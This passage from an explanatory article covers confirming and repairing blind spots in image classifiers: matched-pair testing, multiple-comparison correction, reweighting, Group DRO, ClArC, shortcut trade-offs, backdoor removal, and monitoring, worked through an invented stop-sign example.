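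DEXTER can also write a report on a label. It generates 50 pictures that the classifier assigns to that label, captions them, and uses a language model to summarise the captions and assess whether the label seems biased. The researchers trained one classifier to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties using data with too many young men and too many older women, and another using balanced data. DEXTER reported bias for both age groups in the first classifier and for neither in the second.

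The details are less convincing. The researchers had planted only a gender imbalance, but for the younger group, the report on the biased classifier discussed skin tone and idealised facial features before it mentioned a "slight focus" on men. A developer who acted on that report might start with the wrong problem.

A hundred people rated the four reports, with averages between 3.9 and 4.2 out of 5. They knew in advance whether each classifier had a gender bias, so they were judging whether a report matched a known fault. Carnemolla and colleagues also ran a check that didn't depend on opinion. For 30 ImageNet labels, they added the main feature named in DEXTER's report to a plain request for a picture. On average, the classifier gave the intended label to 81% of these pictures, up from 65% with the plain request. The share rose for 20 labels, stayed the same for seven and fell for three.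 The worst failure was "rifle", for which the report had named people in dark clothing.

A language model that writes such reports may partly be repeating common ideas about how classifiers go wrong. Li and colleagues guarded against this when they tested their agent, which suggests features and then checks them on generated pictures. Some of their 130 models have deliberately unnatural dependences that general knowledge about biased classifiers would do little to reveal. For example, one suit detector gives higher scores when a woman is wearing the suit.

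*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) presents a method that looks for sounds that recur in the explanations of a classifier's decisions. The researchers planted five coincidences in training data, and classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly described three of the four, but described the other, wind, only as "a continuous sound". The researchers also checked models that had not learned a shortcut, and the method raised no false alarms.

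## How is a suspected blind spot confirmed and repaired?

Grouping errors, generating pictures and explaining decisions all produce hypotheses about blind spots, many of them wrong. Only about half of the hypotheses that Johnson and colleagues could check held up. They warn that acting on a wrong hypothesis wastes effort and may make the classifier worse on other groups.

The PlaneSpot example ended with a cluster of 12 stop signs with stickers. The classifier had misread nine of these signs. The audit below follows up on this suspected blind spot. All its numbers are invented.

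### Testing the suspicion on new photographs

The tester first writes down a hypothesis, such as "The classifier misreads stop signs with stickers more often than plain stop signs seen in the same conditions." They decide what counts as a sticker before looking at the classifier's new answers. Otherwise, they might be tempted to exclude a sign the classifier read correctly by deciding that its sticker was too small.

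Next, the tester photographs 200 different stop signs with stickers. For each one, they also photograph the nearest plain stop sign, from the same distance and in similar light. Without this matching, the tester could blame stickers for errors caused by something else that is common where people put them, such as shade from tall buildings.

The classifier misreads 58 of the stickered signs and six of the plain ones. In 54 pairs it misreads only the stickered sign, in two only the plain one, and in four both. With n pairs, of which b have only the stickered sign misread and c only the plain one, the difference in accuracy and its 95% confidence interval are

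(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The estimated gap is 26 percentage points, with an interval from 19.6 to 32.4. The gap is almost certainly real, though it could be just under the 20-point threshold that Johnson and colleagues used.

Johnson and colleagues also suggest looking for examples that contradict a hypothesis, because people tend to notice the ones that support it. Here, the contradicting examples are the 142 stickered signs the classifier read correctly. Only 5 of them have yellow stickers. The classifier misread 41 of the 46 signs with yellow stickers, but only 17 of the 154 with stickers of other colours. The blind spot may therefore be narrower than the tester thought. But the same photographs suggested this new hypothesis, so the tester needs new signs to test it.

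### Adding and removing the sticker

Signs with yellow stickers might also be older or more faded than signs without them. To find out whether the sticker causes the errors, the tester photographs 60 other plain stop signs four times each from a tripod.

| On the sign | Signs misread, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| Yellow square | 53 |
| White square of the same size | 5 |
| Nothing again | 2 |

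The two signs misread at the start are also misread with the yellow square, so the square turned 51 correct answers into wrong ones, a difference of 85 points (interval 76 to 94). The three extra errors with the white square could easily be chance, so the colour matters, and covering part of the sign doesn't explain the failure. The last row shows that the light didn't change the result during the session.

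In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) found that automatic tests also need a placebo like the white square. A program proposed features that a classifier might depend on, edited them in the pictures, and measured how much the classifier's scores changed. When it compared these changes with the effect of trivial edits, it wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. The false confirmations disappeared when Alavi used placebos as the comparison instead.

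### Two ways chance can mislead

The classifier misread 75% of the stickered signs in the original cluster but only 29% of those in the new photographs. PlaneSpot had ranked the cluster first because of its errors, and error rates commonly drop on new examples after this kind of selection.

Selection can even make a slice look weak when the classifier does no worse on it than elsewhere. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 5% of images of every kind, and a program divides 4,800 images into 400 groups of 12. More likely than not, at least one group will contain four or more errors, an error rate of at least 33%. On new images of the same kind, the rate would fall back to about 5%. A tester therefore can't measure how bad a slice is with the same images used to find it.

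New images don't remove the second problem, which is that some hypotheses pass by luck if the tester tries enough of them. With 200 hypotheses, all false, and the usual 5% limit on the p-value, about ten would pass. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference.)

Holm's method corrects for this. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with

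0.05 / (m − k + 1)

The tester stops at the first p-value above its limit and treats that hypothesis and all later ones as unconfirmed. This keeps the chance of even one false confirmation at 5% or less. With 200 hypotheses, the top of the list might look like this.

| Stop signs | p-value | Limit | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With stickers | below 0.000001 | 0.000250 | yes |
| At dusk | 0.000100 | 0.000251 | yes |
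| Leaning | 0.000400 | 0.000253 | no |
| In glare | 0.003000 | 0.000254 | no |

The classifier may still have a real weakness on leaning signs. If the tester had used the old images to narrow the list to ten hypotheses and tested only those on new images, m would be 10 and all four would pass. Narrowing the list before collecting new data therefore makes real weaknesses easier to confirm.

### New training images

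The most direct repair is to add correctly labelled stop signs with yellow stickers to the training set, because they contradict the rule the classifier has learned. The developer has to keep these signs separate from the ones used to test the repair.

If real examples are scarce, a developer can edit existing pictures. Alavi tried this on Waterbirds, a dataset where most birds have a matching background. Replacing the backgrounds exactly, which is possible because the pictures are composites, raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 94.0%. Edits made by an image generator raised it to only 80.0%. One reason is that only 14 to 43% of the generator's accepted edits changed the type of background.

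Edits that damage the object are more harmful. Alavi corrected one of the two shortcuts in a version of the bird data, then deliberately put the wrong kind of bird in 5% of the edited pictures. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%, so a person should check a sample of the edited pictures before training.

### Reweighting and group-robust training

A developer who already has some examples of the slice can give them more weight. A simple way is to weight each image by one divided by the size of its group. If 40 of 40,000 images show stickers, each sticker image then counts as much as 999 images without stickers.

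Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, concentrates on whichever group is doing worst. It looks for the classifier f that solves

minimise max_g L_g(f)

where L_g is the average loss on group g. In practice, the program keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high. A large network can still satisfy this goal by memorising the 40 images. Group DRO therefore usually comes with a strong penalty on large parameters, or with a shorter training run.

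### Correcting the internal representation

Another repair uses the direction v that separates pictures with and without a feature inside the network, as in TCAV. If v has length 1, the method P-ClArC replaces the internal values a of each image with

a′ = a − (v · (a − z)) v

where z is the average for images without the feature. Every sign then has the same amount of "yellow sticker" as an average plain sign, and the later layers can't use it. A related method, RR-ClArC, retrains the network with a penalty on sensitivity to v.

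The projection affects all images, including those where the feature is useful. German right-of-way signs have a yellow centre, so removing a direction that partly represents yellow could make the classifier worse at recognising them.

### Repairs with only eight examples

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five repairs under hard conditions. Most of their data sets had only 800 training and 200 validation images. Each minority group, in which the shortcut pointed to the wrong label, had eight training images and two validation images.

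Besides Group DRO and the two ClArC methods, they tested DFR and CFKD. DFR retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of examples from each group. CFKD alters each image until the classifier's answer changes, and a teacher judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image is added to the training set with its original label.

The table shows worst-group accuracy, in per cent, when the methods that need group labels had the true ones.

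| Task and shortcut | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright or dark square; background | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 53.6 | 88.3 |
| Smiling or not; watermark | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 32.6 | 51.2 |
| Blond or not; gender | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 52.1 |
| Tumour or healthy tissue; hospital | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 45.9 |
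| Stage of ovarian follicle; size | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Most repairs helped, but many left a group with an accuracy near or below 50%, which is no better than guessing. CFKD gave the best results most consistently, though it made the worst group worse in another version of the tumour data. Its lead needs some caution because Bender had helped develop it, and because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. DFR was at a disadvantage because it had no fresh images. The network had usually memorised the 32 images DFR retrained it on, so there was little left to correct.

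The validation images were a poor guide to which version of a repair to keep. A classifier that is right on half of a minority group has a 25% chance of getting both of the group's validation images right, so a developer who tries 20 such versions can expect about five to look perfect. The validation images were misleading for P-ClArC, a repair that has to be applied at a particular layer. On one version of the blond-hair task, layer 1 did best on the validation images, but layer 6 did best on the test images. A developer with ten examples of a rare slice may therefore do better to collect more for validation than to try another repair.

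### Repairs without group labels

Most of these methods require knowing which images belong to the slice. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes identifying them by simply blurring every training image after training has finished and checking whether the network's answer changes. A network learns a shared rule for the common images but has to memorise many of the exceptions, and memorised answers should change more easily.

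On Waterbirds, the classifier's answer changed for about 70% of the birds on the unusual background, compared with 7.3% of land birds on land and 3.5% of water birds on water. Kumar then split each class into images where the answer had changed and images where it had not, and retrained the classifier with equal weight on each part.

| Accuracy on Waterbirds | Ordinary training | Groups found by blurring | True groups |
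|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 85.8% | 88.9% | 92.3% |
| Worst group | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |

This recovers most of the benefit of true labels, even though only 169 of the 462 flagged images belonged to a minority group. But the result comes from one training run on one data set, with a single strength of blur. Starting accuracy also varies between studies. Alavi's ordinary network, of the same type, had a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%, so Kumar's gain of 23.5 points is weak evidence of how the method would compare with others. The method would probably be a poor way to find poisoned images, because a backdoor is itself a shared rule.

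Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also avoid group labels in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. Their method, MARLA, gives more weight to images for which the network assigns the correct label a low probability. It finds the few internal directions along which these images vary most and adjusts the scores only along those directions. With no information about groups, it had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven data sets. On two sets of patient records, it gained 0.9 and 6.1 points over ordinary training.

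### Curing one shortcut can strengthen another

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, trained networks to tell city cars from country cars. The background matched the type of car in 95% of the training pictures, and an object beside the car, such as a stop sign or a cow, also matched it in 95%. An ordinary network lost 14.6 points of accuracy when the background was unusual and 11.3 when the object was. Group DRO with labels for the background alone cut the background loss to 4.2 points but raised the object loss to 26.9. With labels for both, it made both losses smaller than they were with ordinary training.

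Alavi explains this with a simple model in which the evidence adds up. The classifier is right if

s_c + Σ s_j (shortcuts that agree) − Σ s_j (shortcuts that disagree) > 0

where s_c is the strength of the real evidence and s_j that of shortcut j. Suppose the sign itself counts 3, a pole 4 and a junction 2. A stop sign on a school bus at a junction has no pole, so it scores 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, and the classifier is right. If a repair removes the junction shortcut, the score becomes 3 − 4 = −1, and the classifier is wrong. The junction had been helping by accident. For a bus away from a junction, the score rises from −3 to −1, so the worst case has improved although another case now fails.

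The same thing happened with bird photographs in which both the background and a watermark served as shortcuts. Correcting for the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on photographs where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%.

Groups that nobody has named are also at risk. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that optimising for the known group with the worst performance does not directly control performance on an unnamed group, and can make it worse than ordinary training would.

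After a repair, the tester has to repeat the whole audit on fresh images, including the slices that were fine before. In the invented example, the developer adds 500 images of stop signs with yellow stickers to the training data and retrains the classifier.

| Signs | Fresh images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, yellow sticker | 100 | 12% | 93% |
| Stop, other sticker | 200 | 89% | 92% |
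| Stop, plain | 300 | 97% | 97% |
| Right of way | 300 | 98% | 90% |

The repair worked on stop signs, but the new classifier seems to associate yellow with "stop". It misreads 26 right-of-way signs that the old one got right and correctly reads only two that the old one got wrong. Accuracy on right-of-way signs therefore fell by eight points, with an interval from about 5 to 11. A test of stop signs alone would have missed this drop. The next training set should also contain more right-of-way signs, and the full test should be repeated after retraining.

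### Has a backdoor gone?

If a yellow square changes 85% of answers and a white one changes almost none, the yellow square could well be a planted trigger. The developer should search the training set for stop signs that have yellow squares and are labeled "speed limit". If there are any, the best repair is to remove them and train a new network from scratch.

A buyer who has only the finished network has to repair the network itself. The TrojAI programme took on this task in 2022, and Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without damaging normal performance is still an unsolved problem. The methods they studied can reduce the threat, but a defender can't be certain that the backdoor is entirely gone.

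Even if the repaired network correctly classifies all 60 signs with the yellow square, its error rate with that square could still be as high as 5% by the rule of three. More importantly, the test covers only that square. A trigger recovered by inversion is often an imperfect copy, so retraining may teach the network to ignore the copy while the original still works. There may also be a second trigger, since some TrojAI models had up to four. The proofs about undetectable backdoors also imply that, for some networks, no practical test could determine whether a backdoor remains.

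### When a repair is not possible

A company can keep a car out of snowy regions, but stickers can appear on signs in any region. It could instead restrict what the classifier decides. For example, the car could take the positions of stop signs from a map and use the classifier only to add signs to those on the map. This wouldn't help where a sign is too new to be on the map, but it would make a sticker much less dangerous at known junctions.

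Passing doubtful cases to a person requires a way to recognise them. The classifier's own confidence isn't a reliable guide, because the classifier can be confidently wrong about a stickered sign. Suppose a separate program catches 90% of stickered signs and wrongly flags 1% of plain ones. If 0.1% of a million stop signs have stickers, it passes on 900 stickered signs and 9,990 plain ones. People could review that many photographs for a road inventory. A moving car can't wait for an answer, so it would have to slow down and prepare to stop at every flagged sign. The person can also be wrong, as Waymo's remote assistant was about the school bus.

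Reese and colleagues recommend combining several safeguards, including input filters and continuous monitoring, because none is enough alone. Monitoring also catches groups that didn't exist when the developer tested the classifier. Gourabathina and colleagues give the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, when new variants, vaccines and treatments kept changing which groups of patients mattered.

For stop signs, cars could report every place where the classifier and the map disagree, and people could check those pictures. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the classifier's confident answers, since the map may be wrong too. The company needs to record how many stickered signs the cars encountered and how many they misread. It should decide before release what error rate would make it withdraw the classifier. It should also keep counting after an update, since Waymo's cars kept passing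 school buses after an update.
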